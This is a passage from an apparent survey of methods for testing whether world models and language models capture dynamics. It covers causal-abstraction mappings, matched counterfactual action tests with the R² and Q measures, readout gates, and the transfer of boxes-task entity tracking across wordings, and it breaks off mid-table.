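A more general objection applies to all these methods. To claim that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. To test the mapping, the researcher usually runs the network on two texts, maps both sets of activations to variables, and copies one variable, such as an apple's location, from the second text into the first. The researcher then maps the result back to activations and lets the network continue. The mapping passes if the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same change.

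*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be any function. In its experiments, language models with random weights perfectly matched a simple algorithm under a flexible enough mapping. The task was to choose which of two names completes a sentence, and these models couldn't do it.

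The boxes world shows roughly how this can happen. If every text produces different activations, an unrestricted mapping can work like a lookup table. To put the apple in Box 3, it substitutes some set of activations for which the network happens to output "Box 3". The mapping then contains the algorithm, just as the probe contained the rule.

One reply is to restrict the mapping in advance, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition does by requiring simple functions. Sutter and colleagues accept that this blocks the proof, but the theory doesn't specify how simple the functions must be. With Othello-GPT, a rule that allowed only linear probes, combined with the labels black and white, would have rejected a representation that turned out to be linear under different labels.

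Another reply is to run the complete procedure on an untrained network. If the mapping succeeds there too, its success on the trained network isn't evidence that the network learned the dynamics. Researchers can use this test to limit the mapping's flexibility to a level at which it fails on untrained networks.

Long rollouts help in a different way, by testing the network's own updates. In Liu and Chen's design, the mapping edits the hidden state once, and the network then runs for 12 steps without it. Even a very flexible mapping could only choose the starting point, and no starting point leads to the right future unless the network's updates are right. The rollouts therefore support the claim that the network can predict, but not the claim that the edited directions represent velocity, because a flexible mapping could reproduce the whole hidden state that the network would have had after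 observing the other velocity. The simplicity of the mapping, which uses four directions and a linear formula, supports the claim about velocity.

But even a linear edit can mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Suppose a network has two relevant activations, a and b. Activation a is 1 if the apple is in Box 1 and −1 if it is in Box 3, but no later part of the network uses it. Activation b affects the answer but is always 0 in normal operation. A researcher looks for the direction along which replacing the value best changes the answer, and finds the diagonal halfway between a and b. Copying the value along this diagonal from (a, b) = (−1, 0) into (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The answer changes as it would if the network read the apple's location from this direction, but it changes only because the edit made b nonzero and so activated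 a normally dormant pathway.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this diagnosis. They show that explanations most people would accept can also count as illusions under this definition, and they attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. The two sides disagree about how often the problem occurs, but the arithmetic of the example isn't in doubt.

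An evaluator can check for it by splitting the edit into its parts. In the example, changing a alone has no effect on the answer, and b never varies unless someone edits it. How the researcher found the direction also matters, because a search for whatever changes the output most will favour dormant pathways if they exist. Liu and Chen took their directions from differences between states that the network reaches on its own, so a pathway that never varies in those states couldn't have contributed to them.

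## Testing whether the model predicts what actions cause

The action claim concerns what would happen if someone acted differently. Changing the action tests this directly, because someone can carry out the same action in the environment and give it to the model as input, then compare the results. Editing the network's activations helps little, because activations have no counterpart in the environment to compare against.

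### Two actions from one state

The matched test has four steps.

1. Put the environment in some state and save that state completely, including velocities and contacts that a picture wouldn't show.
2. Carry out one action for a fixed time and record a quantity of interest, such as how far a block has moved. Restore the saved state and do the same with a second action.
3. Give the model the observations that led up to the saved state, and have it predict the outcome of each action.
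4. Subtract one real outcome from the other to get the real effect, Δ, and one predicted outcome from the other to get the predicted effect, Δ̂.

The subtraction removes whatever would have happened under both actions. If a block is already sliding, most of its movement has nothing to do with the choice between two pushes, and a model can predict that movement well without knowing what a push does. The effect score is the skill score from earlier, with "the action makes no difference" as its baseline:

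R² = 1 − Σ(Δ̂ − Δ)² / ΣΔ²

A model that ignores the action therefore scores 0, and a negative score means that the predicted effects are worse than none at all.

Suppose the block will slide 10 cm if nobody touches it. A push from behind adds 1 cm and a push from the front subtracts 1 cm, so the real effects are 1 and −1. The model predicts that either push adds 2 cm. Its errors are 1 and 3, whose squares add up to 10, while the squared errors of the no-effect baseline add up to 2. So R² = 1 − 10/2 = −4. The model responds to actions, since any push changes its prediction, but predicting no effect would give a smaller total squared error.

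The score depends on what each action is compared with. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each outcome with the average over all the actions tried from the same start. This splits the squared error exactly into two parts, the error in the average (the centre) and the error in how the outcomes differ from the average (the responses). In the example, the two pushes lead to 11 cm and 9 cm, and the model predicts 12 cm for both. The mean squared error is 5, of which 4 comes from the centre, because the model's average is 12 instead of 10, and 1 comes from the responses. The paper's measure Q divides the response error by the size of the real responses. Here Q is 1, the value for a model that predicts no difference between actions. The same predictions therefore score very badly when compared with "no push" but are only uninformative when compared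 with the average push. Both descriptions are accurate, but an evaluator has to choose one comparison before seeing the results.

A measure that uses only the size of an effect can miss a serious error. Yu and colleagues suggest comparing the distance between two actions' real outcomes with the distance between the model's predictions for them, as a complement to comparing predictions directly with real outcomes. A model that swapped the two pushes, predicting −1 and 1 cm instead of 1 and −1 cm, would match the real distance of 2 cm exactly, even though its R² would be −3.

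Restoring a state is easy in a simulator and difficult with real robots. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a minimum test that tries a few actions from matched starting states on a handful of tabletop tasks, scored on simple quantities such as the positions of the gripper and the object. If the state can be restored only approximately, repeating one action several times shows how much the results vary when the action stays the same. Recorded data can replace the resets only if it covers the alternative actions and nothing outside the recorded history influenced both the choice of action and its result. The data used to train models on human video seldom meets these conditions, because the actions are guessed by another network.

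### Shuffled and masked actions

Two easier controls need no resets. In the shuffled-action control, the evaluator gives the model the actions from a different recording and checks whether its error rises. In the masked-action control, the evaluator instead replaces each action with a neutral value, such as the average action. Both can detect a model that has learned what the policy usually does instead of what actions cause. *AnyGoal* (2026) points out that this can happen wherever the policy chose from a narrow range of actions, because a model can then fit the data without using its action input.

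The increase in error varies widely. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), shuffling the actions increased the pixel error of several video models by 98 to 102% in one experiment and 62 to 77% in another. On scenes unlike the training data, the increase was 20 to 26%. The models may have relied less on the actions there, but the percentage would also be smaller if the error with the real actions was already high, or if the shuffled actions, which came from the same task, resembled the real ones.

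Testing with several kinds of false input is more informative than testing with one. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) tests whether a model can tell the sign of a hidden velocity after a period without observations. Always guessing the more common sign is correct 53% of the time.

| Action input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct actions | 77.0% |
| No actions | 73.3% |
| Shuffled actions | 68.5% |
| Wrong actions | about 64% |

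The 13-point gap between correct and wrong actions shows that the model uses the actions it is given. But it does almost as well without any actions, so most of its advantage over the most common answer doesn't come from them. Reporting only the first and last rows would make the actions look more useful than they were.

If shuffling the actions doesn't change a model's error, the result is harder to interpret, because the actions may have had no visible effect. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, copied the full state of a simulator of soft objects and ran the copies with different forces. The particles always moved differently, but in 41.5% of cases the next images were identical in every pixel, so there was no difference for a model to predict. The force also stayed the same for three images at a time, so a model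 could often infer the action from the object's current motion. Even when the force changed, shuffling altered the error of four trained models by less than 0.04%.

To check whether the images were the only problem, Subramanian tested two of the models on the 579 cases with the most visible differences. When the action changed, the models' predictions moved only about 7% and 15% as far as the encodings of the real images did. Changing the encoded state by the distance between those real encodings moved the predictions about 14 and 7 times as far as changing the action did. So the two predictors did respond to changes in their input, but they underused the action. However, the forces were so weak that a typical change of force moved the object by less than a thousandth of a pixel in one step, so training put little pressure on the models to learn its effect.

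A clear rise in error doesn't establish that the model predicts what actions cause, either. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) rightly concludes that a collapse in accuracy after shuffling shows that the model uses its action input. The model may still use that input badly. Min and colleagues ran both controls on 20 trained models, covering five designs and four simulated tasks. Every model's one-step error rose, by at least 20% with masked actions and 34% with shuffled ones. They then ran the matched test on four of the designs, and several predicted the differences between actions worse than a model that always predicts no difference.

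Two numbers describe how a model gets the differences wrong. The gain g is the size of the predicted responses divided by the size of the real ones, and the cosine c measures how well their directions agree, from −1 to 1. Then

Q = 1 + g² − 2gc,

which is above 1 whenever the gain is more than twice the cosine. On TwoRoom, a navigation task, two designs called PreJEPA and DINO-WM had almost exactly the right gain, but their cosines were 0.43 and 0.29. That gives Q of about 1.1 and 1.5. A third design, PLDM, had a cosine of 0.97 and a Q of 0.07 on the same task, so the test was not impossible.

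The two kinds of test conflict partly because the shuffling and masking controls covered one step of prediction, while the matched test covered five. For DreamerV3 on PushT, where an agent pushes a block into place, Q rose from 0.84 after one step to 1.34 after five because the directions diverged.

A model can also improve its score by predicting smaller effects, without learning anything more about their direction. With a cosine of 0.4, the formula gives Q = 1.2 at a gain of 1 and Q = 0.84 at a gain of 0.4, so shrinking the predictions takes the model from worse than predicting no effect to better. Ordinary training on squared error rewards this. When Min and colleagues trained one model further on PushT, its gain at 20 steps fell from 0.71 to 0.25, with no clear change in direction. A score slightly better than the baseline still requires some agreement in direction, but evaluators should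 report gain and cosine alongside Q.

### Three gates before a verdict

Many models for control predict internal activations, not positions or speeds. To test whether such a model predicts how an action changes speed, an evaluator needs a readout, a probe that estimates speed from the activations. A bad score may then come from the readout rather than the model. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, addresses this problem with three gates, applied in a fixed order.

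1. Capture: can the readout recover the quantity from the model's encoding of real states that it has not seen before?
2. Resolution: when someone carries out the different actions in the environment and the model encodes the real endpoints, can the same readout recover the real differences between them?
3. Propagation: when the model predicts the endpoints itself, how do the differences that the readout finds compare with no effect, and with what it found at the real endpoints?

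Vakalis fixes the readout and the pass marks on separate data before scoring any model, and interprets the result of the third gate only if the model passed the first two.

The second gate is necessary because an effect is a difference between two readings, and it may be much smaller than the quantity itself. Suppose speeds in the test have a standard deviation of 1 and the readout has a typical error of 0.6. The readout explains 64% of the variance in speed, so it passes the first gate. But suppose the actions change the speed by only about 0.3. If the errors at the two endpoints are independent, the error in the difference has a variance of 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, against a mean squared effect of 0.09. The R² for effects is then 1 − 0.72/0.09 = −7. This score comes from applying the readout to real endpoints, so a model with flawless dynamics would get the same one. If the two errors instead have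 a correlation of 0.95, they mostly cancel and R² rises to 0.6, although the readout's accuracy on speed is the same in both cases.

A failed gate therefore leaves open whether the model captures the dynamics. Noise in the readout could produce a poor propagation score, or a good one by chance. Failure at the first gate does count against the narrower claim that this kind of readout can recover the state, though a more flexible probe might recover it.

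Failed gates are common. Vakalis examined three training runs of TD-MPC2, a model trained to predict rewards and values as well as its own next internal state. The tests covered an earlier and a later snapshot of each run, two sets of starting states and two sizes of action change. All 24 combinations failed one of the first two gates, so Vakalis gives no verdict on the dynamics of any of them. From states that a trained policy visits, the readout recovered the current speed in the later snapshots but not the effects of the actions. From randomly generated states, it couldn't recover even the speed.

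The result can also depend on which activations the evaluator uses. DreamerV3 represents its current state as a set of probabilities from which it draws a sample. A readout from the unnormalised scores used to compute the probabilities passed the first gate in all four versions that Vakalis tested, but a readout from the sample passed in none. An evaluator who had tried only the sample might have concluded that the model doesn't represent the quantity.

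### What the audit found

The main experiment uses Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and measures how changes to its motor commands alter the speed of its torso after five simulator steps. LeWorldModel learns from video, without rewards, to predict its own encoding of the next image. PreJEPA, the design used in the TwoRoom test, learns only the prediction step and takes its encoding from an existing image network. Vakalis tested each model on 96 groups of situations, each with three starting states and six matched changes of command. Vakalis also tested LeWorldModel on Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object and the measured quantity is the speed of the hinge.

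| Task and model | Speed read from real states, R² | Effects read from real endpoints, R² | Effects in the model's predictions, R² | Clearly worse than no effect | Worse than real endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

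Vakalis gives no formula for R² but describes a value below zero as worse than predicting no effect, which matches the definition used for the sliding block. The LeWorldModel results on Cheetah are thus the same kind of failure as the model that scored −4, and the diagnosis is similar. The predicted effects on speed were 1.7 to 2.6 times as large as the real ones and almost unrelated to them in direction. If the cosine is zero, R² is −g², which for those gains runs from about −2.9 to −6.8 and fits the reported scores well.

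Comparing all of the model's activations would have hidden the failure, because the predicted and real changes agreed well, with cosines of 0.85 to 0.89. The overall cosine can be high even when the predicted change in speed is wrong, because speed accounts for only a small part of the activations. For example, if the real change is 10 in an irrelevant direction and 1 in the direction that encodes speed, and the model predicts 10 and −2, the cosine is still about 0.96.

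The second column of R² values shows how well the readout recovers real effects from real endpoints, which limits how well any prediction can score. On Cheetah, the readout explained only 13 to 20% of the variation in real effects for LeWorldModel, so the exact size of the negative scores is less informative than their sign. The sign is reliable because the same readout did better than predicting no effect when given real endpoints, and far worse when given predicted ones. PreJEPA had a higher upper limit, 0.39, but scored near zero because its predicted effects were too small. For this quantity, it was little better than a model without an action input.

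Finger Spin is the best evidence against a general verdict on LeWorldModel. The real effects of actions were easy to read there, and two of the three training runs recovered roughly 40 to 45% of what the readout found at the real endpoints. The third did worse than predicting no effect. The runs differ only in their random seed, so one run would have been a poor guide to the others. The starting states matter too. When Vakalis tested LeWorldModel on new Cheetah situations that started from states a trained policy visits, it failed the second gate, and the test could neither repeat nor overturn the severe result.

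In every case that passed the first two gates, all 11 trained models predicted endpoints that were worse than the real ones by more than chance. This result is weaker but still important. It rules out perfect prediction of these effects, which nobody would claim. Only the four clearly negative scores are strong evidence against the action claim, and each applies to one quantity, one time span and one set of situations.

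### When the reward looks right

Researchers often judge a model for control by how well it predicts reward, the number the agent is trying to maximise. Vakalis compared this with a simpler measure of dynamics, which compares several quantities in a model's predicted future with those in the real future under the same actions. It doesn't use matched pairs of actions or gates. Vakalis tested five released versions of TD-MPC2, of different sizes, on making Cheetah run.

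Reward-prediction error was small in all five models, between 0.03 and 0.09. The return, the total reward the agent collected, varied widely and tended to be lower where the error in dynamics was higher (rank correlation −0.90). The largest model had one of the lowest reward-prediction errors but the worst error in dynamics, and its return collapsed, so selecting it for its reward predictions would have been a mistake.

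The evidence is limited. With five models, a rank correlation of −0.90 means the two rankings are one swap of neighbours away from exact opposites. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this negative would occur about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). The five sizes also share one training recipe, so they are not independent, and all the results come from one task. Vakalis therefore treats the results as a warning sign rather than a rule for choosing models.

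The simpler measure and the gated one can also give conflicting results. By the simpler measure, LeWorldModel had less than half the error of a TD-MPC2 model trained on the same task (0.38 against 0.84), but in the gated test its predicted action effects were less accurate than predicting no effect. Min and colleagues' split suggests that both can be true because a model can predict well what happens whichever action is taken, but predict badly what differs between actions. In their data, a lower total error usually didn't hide a worse response, but the two errors clearly moved in opposite directions in one of 40 comparisons, where a change in training lowered the total error on PushT by 0.041 and raised the response error.

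### Accurate for what?

Nobody can check every effect of every action, and many errors have no practical consequence. If a person cares only whether the apple ends up in Box 3, a model that is wrong about the key is as useful as a perfect one. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model has no accuracy apart from its use. They want researchers to declare a "decision contract" that names the tasks, policies, available actions, time span and purpose. Chu and colleagues likewise define the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. Reinforcement learning has a precise version of this idea called value equivalence. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they lead to the same updated estimates of value, whatever else they get wrong.

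This argument also applies to the matched test, since Vakalis had to choose torso speed and five steps, and presents every result as relative to such choices. The disagreement is about whether a score based on reward or value can replace the direct test of action effects. Vakalis's second piece of evidence on this question comes from ranking the five TD-MPC2 models. A standard check on their value estimates gave exactly the same order as errors in dynamics that affect value, but this order correlated only weakly (0.30) with the ranking by errors in all the measured quantities. Value-based scores can thus be correct about what they measure and still miss wrong action effects elsewhere.

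A defender of the decision-relative view can answer part of this objection well. The return fell, so a test of actual decisions would have exposed the largest model. Reward-prediction error failed to do so, but it is only a stand-in for decision quality. Yu and colleagues also criticize such stand-ins, citing older findings that accuracy at predicting the next step is often unrelated to success at control. This answer works less well for claims about dynamics. An agent can succeed at one task with a model that predicts the wrong effects for other actions. The model then meets the decision-relative standard, but the claim that it predicts what actions cause is still false for those other actions.

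Min and colleagues examined which errors matter for choosing actions. For each of 256 starting states per task, they had 300 candidate plans whose real outcomes they knew. They replaced either the centre or the responses in the models' predictions with the true values, then checked how well the corrected predictions ranked the plans. The centre was the larger source of error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting the responses led to better choices than correcting the centre, and correcting the centre was not clearly better in any of the 16.

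An error in the centre of the predictions can still lead to the wrong choice of plan. Suppose two plans would leave a block at 9 cm and 11 cm, and the goal is 10.5 cm, so the second plan is better. A model that predicts 10 cm and 12 cm has the difference between the plans exactly right but ranks the first plan higher. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel, in which the agent carried out an average of the best-ranked plans, repairing the centre helped more than repairing the differences on two tasks. The studies differ in models, plans and procedure, so it is unknown why this result reverses the earlier one.

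Predicting the effects of actions more accurately doesn't guarantee better decisions either. On Reacher, which involves moving a jointed arm to a target, one change in training reduced the response error by about 8%. Planning success changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5, so it's unclear whether planning improved. Sometimes planning fails for reasons unrelated to the dynamics. On Cube, a task about moving a block, Min and colleagues encoded the real outcome of every plan and measured its distance from the encoded goal. The resulting ranking of plans was almost unrelated to how close the block came to its goal, so better predictions of action effects couldn't help a planner that relies on this distance.

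In their survey of models for robots and vehicles, Wang and colleagues distinguish a "controllable" model, which predicts how interventions change the environment, from an "actionable" one, which also measurably improves behaviour. Yu and colleagues also keep the test of action effects separate, because success at planning depends on the planner, the reward model and the data as well. If a benchmark must report a single number, they propose multiplying the score by a set of pass-or-fail results, so that a model that fails on action effects gets zero, however well an agent plans with it. For robots that handle objects on a table, their example of a pass mark is ranking the effects of actions correctly at least 70% of the time.

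## The same environment described in different words

A model may predict the effects of actions correctly only when the text presents them in a familiar way. The simplest part of the transfer claim concerns wording. A model that has learned how objects move between boxes should also succeed when the text describes the same events in other words.

### One episode in two templates

A template change alters the wording, names, order or format of a description but not the states and transitions of the environment. Here is one episode in two templates. The second uses instructions and object names from Kim and Schuster.

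*The apple is in Box 1, the key and the coin are in Box 2, Box 3 is empty. Move the key from Box 2 to Box 3. Remove the coin from Box 2. Box 3 contains the*

*Container C is empty, the furby and the icicle are in Container B, the pomelo is in Container A. Pick up the furby in Container B and place it into Container C. Take the icicle out of Container B. Container C contains the*

If "furby" stands for the key, "icicle" for the coin and "pomelo" for the apple, both texts describe the same sequence of states, and the answers ("key" and "furby") match. The opening facts can appear in any order, but the instructions usually can't. Putting the watch into Box 1 and then moving it to Box 2 leaves it in Box 2, while reversing those steps leaves it in Box 1.

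Raw accuracy on the new template can mislead, because a shortcut may work better in one template than in another. The transfer measure therefore subtracts a baseline's accuracy in each template separately:

D_old = A_old − B_old and D_new = A_new − B_new,

where A is the model's accuracy and B is the baseline's. Take a baseline that names a random object from the same sentence as the box, and a box that holds one object. If each sentence mentions two objects, the baseline is right 50% of the time. If the new template puts all 14 objects into one long sentence, it is right 7% of the time. A model that used only this shortcut would lose 43 points, but D would be zero in both templates, so there was no knowledge of the dynamics to transfer.

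A fall in D weakens the transfer claim much more than the prediction claim. A program that applies every rule perfectly but can parse only the first template would fail every question written in the second.

### What transferred in the boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task after finding that single words could reveal the answers in earlier data. In the Alchemy texts that Li, Nye and Andreas used, two thirds of the changed beakers were now empty. An instruction to drain a beaker reveals that it is empty, whatever it held before. The probe on the language model got only 3.1% of the other changed beakers right. Its success on changed beakers, which looked like evidence that the model encoded more than the opening description, came almost entirely from the empty ones.

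The boxes task avoids such words. Each episode has seven boxes with up to three objects each, and 12 random instructions that always fit the situation. The researchers ask about every box at the start and after each instruction, which gives 7 × 13 = 91 questions per episode. An answer is correct only if it names exactly the objects in the box, in any order. Every opening description in the test differs from those in the training data and the worked examples by more than its object names, so a model can't succeed by putting new nouns into a remembered answer.

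The random baseline picks zero to three objects from the clauses that mention the box. If it picks each number equally often and three objects are available, it is right about a one-object box 1 time in 12. If it chose among all 14 objects in a typical episode, it would be right only 1 time in 56. The researchers report accuracy by the number of instructions that affected the queried box, with separate results for boxes whose contents match the opening description and boxes whose contents differ from it.

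In the first experiment, the models saw two worked examples and received no further training. GPT-3 and two sizes of Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. Among the four models in the main comparison, only text-davinci-003, from the GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat the random baseline on changed boxes. It was still right more than 25% of the time after seven instructions had affected a box. GPT-4 did considerably better in a later test, but its accuracy also fell with more instructions.

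The researchers then rewrote the worked examples with containers, icicles and "take out", but kept the original wording in the test questions. The accuracy of text-davinci-003 fell slightly, and only for boxes affected by more than two instructions. This rules out the explanation that the model was filling in a pattern from the examples. However, it is a weak test of transfer between wordings, because the model was trained on a large part of the internet, which contained both wordings many times.

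In the second experiment, the researchers had more control because they trained a smaller model, T5-base, on the task itself and varied how the training texts differed from the test.

| What differed between training and test | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the episodes | Nearly perfect |
| Object names | Slightly worse |
| Object names and all the wording | Much worse, but above the random baseline |
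| Names and wording, with at most two instructions per training text | No better than the random baseline |

T5 performed only slightly worse with new names but much worse with new wording. It failed completely when the new wording was combined with longer sequences of instructions, as the last row shows. Longer sequences alone did less damage, so testing the two changes only separately would have missed this failure. Pretraining also mattered, since a T5 network that started from random weights almost always answered that the box was empty, even when the wording was unchanged.

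Two further variants used instructions that a reader can interpret only by knowing the current state. One added an instruction to move the contents of one box to another, without naming the objects. The other omitted adjectives where the situation made them unnecessary, so "the brain" could mean the small brain if the box held no other. On both variants, text-davinci-003 beat the baseline after a few instructions, but its performance fell quickly toward the baseline as the number of instructions grew. T5 had trained on these wordings, yet it made almost all its errors on episodes that contained them. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain those errors, so they are more direct evidence about state tracking than the drop in performance when "remove" was changed to "take out".

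Even the answer format affected the scores. The GPT models were more accurate when they described all seven boxes than when they described only one. Flan-T5 often stopped after the first box when asked for all seven, so the researchers asked it about each box separately.

### Did the models need code?

In the first experiment, every GPT-3.5 model did better than every GPT-3 model, and all the GPT-3.5 models had trained on code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* tests whether code training explains the difference by comparing open models with versions of the same models trained further on code. The code-trained version was clearly better on affected boxes for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and for DeepSeek at 7 billion. Gains were small for Llama 2 at 7 billion and for Gemma. The amount of code may explain part of this, since DeepSeek's code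 version trained on 2 trillion additional tokens and Llama's on 500 billion. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, although some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code datasets. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, answered correctly for 64.9% of the affected boxes.

All these results come from the standard boxes template, whose short, uniform commands resemble a program. Training on code may have improved the models' ability to track changing states, or only their ability to read program-like text. Testing the same pairs on ordinary prose would help distinguish these explanations.

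### Stories about tidying a room

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) take the second explanation seriously. They argue that the boxes task resembles running a program more than reading, and that earlier estimates of the required model size may reflect this. Their own test uses short stories. In a typical story, Mia puts a pen into a box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet into the box. The question might be where the coin is.

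The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. In the explicit version of each level, people and models name the object's location. In the implicit version, people choose between two continuations, one of which has the character pick up the object from the wrong place. Models pass if they assign the correct continuation a higher probability, so guessing is right half the time.

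The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers, who had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They tested people on the first four levels only. For each task, they excluded anyone who scored below 50%, which left 41 people for the explicit task and 43 for the implicit one. Each model answered 550 questions per task, covering all five levels.

| Who answered | Explicit | Implicit |
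|---|---|---|
| People, levels 1 to 4 | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| People, level 1 only | 87.2% | 89.0% |
| People, level 4 only | 65.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | not analysed | 53.5% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | not analysed | 89.6% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, before instruction tuning | chance or below | 88.5% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, after instruction tuning | 55.3% | 78.0% |

Pythia reached human-level accuracy on the implicit task at 410 million parameters, less than a tenth of the size of the smallest code-trained model that had tracked the boxes robustly. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect at every level. Pythia's training data was mostly natural language but included some code, so Drożdż and Heilbron don't conclude that models can learn to track objects without code.

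Some stories also replaced "key" with the invented word "kel", and others had the character pick up a volcano or happiness. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of that on the ordinary stories. The models were still sensitive to the change, since they assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower. Together with T5's small loss on unfamiliar names, this is good evidence that changing nouns alone is an easy transfer test.

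People missed 11 to 13% of the questions at level 1, where nothing moves after the character has put the object away. Those errors probably reflect haste or inattention, so only the further decline at higher levels measures the difficulty of tracking. How recently the story had mentioned the object had no significant effect, so it doesn't explain the decline. Excluding low scorers raised the human average and so set a stricter standard for the models.

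The stories support the view that the boxes format was the obstacle, but the two tests differ in much more than wording. The boxes questions are about what a place contains, while the story questions are about where an object is. The stories also have fewer places and fewer moves, and the implicit task offers two choices instead of requiring an exact list.

A model can solve all 22 example stories that the researchers published by finding the last sentence that mentions the object and answering with the last place named in that sentence. This rule also works for invented words. It needs no record of the other objects, though one could defend it as the correct dynamics of this small world, since every move succeeds and an object stays wherever someone last put it. To answer a question in the boxes task, a model would have to apply such a rule to every object that might be in the box, and the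 rule fails when an instruction moves a box's contents without naming them.

A fairer comparison would use the same episodes in both wordings and ask both kinds of question about each version. If the story wording raised accuracy on both questions, the command wording had made the task harder. If asking about an object raised accuracy in both wordings, the earlier question was harder.

The clearest evidence about format comes from comparing the implicit and explicit versions of the story test. In the implicit version, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters preferred the right continuation 88.5% of the time. In the explicit version, where it had to name the place, it did no better than chance. Instruction tuning improved the explicit scores of OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 points but didn't improve their implicit scores. An evaluator who used only the explicit version would have concluded that the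 untuned model couldn't follow the stories.

### Reliance on surface form or a failure to read

A drop in performance on a new template has two main explanations. The model's predictions may depend on particular phrases, such as "to Box 3" at the end of an instruction. Or the model may be unable to process the new format, in which case the result doesn't show whether it captures the dynamics.

Comprehension questions that involve no state change can separate these explanations. One kind asks about a box that no instruction has affected. In the code-pretraining comparisons, Llama 7B was right about 97.93% of such boxes but only 4.34% of the boxes that at least one instruction had affected. It could clearly read the opening description and answer in the required format, so its failure on the affected boxes had another cause. These questions don't test whether a model understands the instructions.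 To test that, an evaluator can ask which object an instruction names and which box it names as the destination, since neither answer depends on the state.

Suppose a model scores 98% on comprehension questions and 80% on tracking questions about affected boxes in the old template. In the first new template, it scores 97% and 35%. Comprehension barely changes, so the fall in tracking is good evidence that the model's tracking depends on surface form. In the second new template, it scores 55% and 30%, which is harder to interpret. If the model must read one sentence correctly to answer a tracking question, the reading problem alone would lower the tracking score from 80% to about 45% (80 × 55/98). If it must read three, and its errors are independent, the expected score is about 14%. The observed 30% lies between these, so it doesn't show whether tracking also depends on surface form. In the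 first template, the same calculation gives 79% and 78%, so the number of sentences hardly matters. Evaluators should therefore require a high comprehension score before they interpret tracking scores, as Vakalis did for readouts.

One new template isn't enough, because any single wording may have a peculiarity that makes a model fail. Replacing "Box" with "Crate", "Bin" and "Tub" gives three nearly identical templates. Independent templates differ in their verbs, the order of the opening facts, labels and layout, and preferably have different authors. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B retrieves an object partly by its position in the sequence of objects in the text, which is a reason to vary the order. They also found that largely different parts of the network link an object to its box in "The watch is in Box 1" and "Put the watch into Box 1", although later parts use the result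 in the same form. A model could therefore handle one of these phrasings and fail on the other.

The uncertainty also has to reflect the number of templates. If an evaluator writes the same episodes in K templates and asks n questions in each, the variance of the average accuracy is roughly

τ²/K + p(1 − p)/(Kn),

where τ is the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy across templates and p is its average accuracy. More questions per template shrink only the second term. The narrative study has this limitation, since its published examples at each level all follow one sequence of sentences. Its 550 questions per model give a precise score for those stories but say little about other ways of telling them.

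Suppose a model scores 62%, 55%, 70%, 31% and 57% on five new templates, with 200 questions in each. The average is 55%. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 58%, which describes only these five templates. Treating the five templates as a sample of possible templates widens the interval to about 37% to 73%. If the model scored 80% on its training template and the baseline scores 10% everywhere, D_old is 70 points and D_new is between about 27 and 63. The evaluator can conclude that accuracy falls on new wordings in general, but the estimated drop ranges from about 7 to 43 points.

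If the model also failed the comprehension questions for the template with 31%, the evaluator should drop that template. The average then rises to 61%, with an interval of about 50% to 72%, and D_new is between 40 and 62 points, still below 70. The evaluator must base the rule for dropping templates on the comprehension scores and set it before seeing the tracking results, because removing the worst template afterwards would improve any model's average.

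## New combinations and new questions

A test can use familiar wording and still require something that no training text contained. In the boxes world, a test can do this in four ways.

| What is new | Example | A shortcut that fits the training texts |
|---|---|---|
| A pairing of object and operation | Removing the watch, when earlier texts removed only the other objects | Remember the effect of each pairing separately |
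| The length of the sequence | Ten instructions, after training on at most four | Read only the last four instructions |
| A value outside the training range | Four objects in one box, after training on at most two | Name at most two objects |
| The question | "How many boxes are empty?", after training only on "Box 3 contains the" | Work out only the box that the question names |

The dynamics are the same in every row, so a model that has learned them should do about as well as before, provided it interprets the question correctly. A model that relies on a shortcut can answer perfectly on the training texts and fail on the new ones.

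### Holding out a combination

To test new pairings, an evaluator has to withhold some combinations from training while still including every object and every operation. The four objects and three operations form 12 pairings, and the evaluator could reserve three for the test.

| | Apple | Key | Coin | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put | training | test | training | training |
| Remove | training | training | training | test |
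| Move | training | training | test | training |

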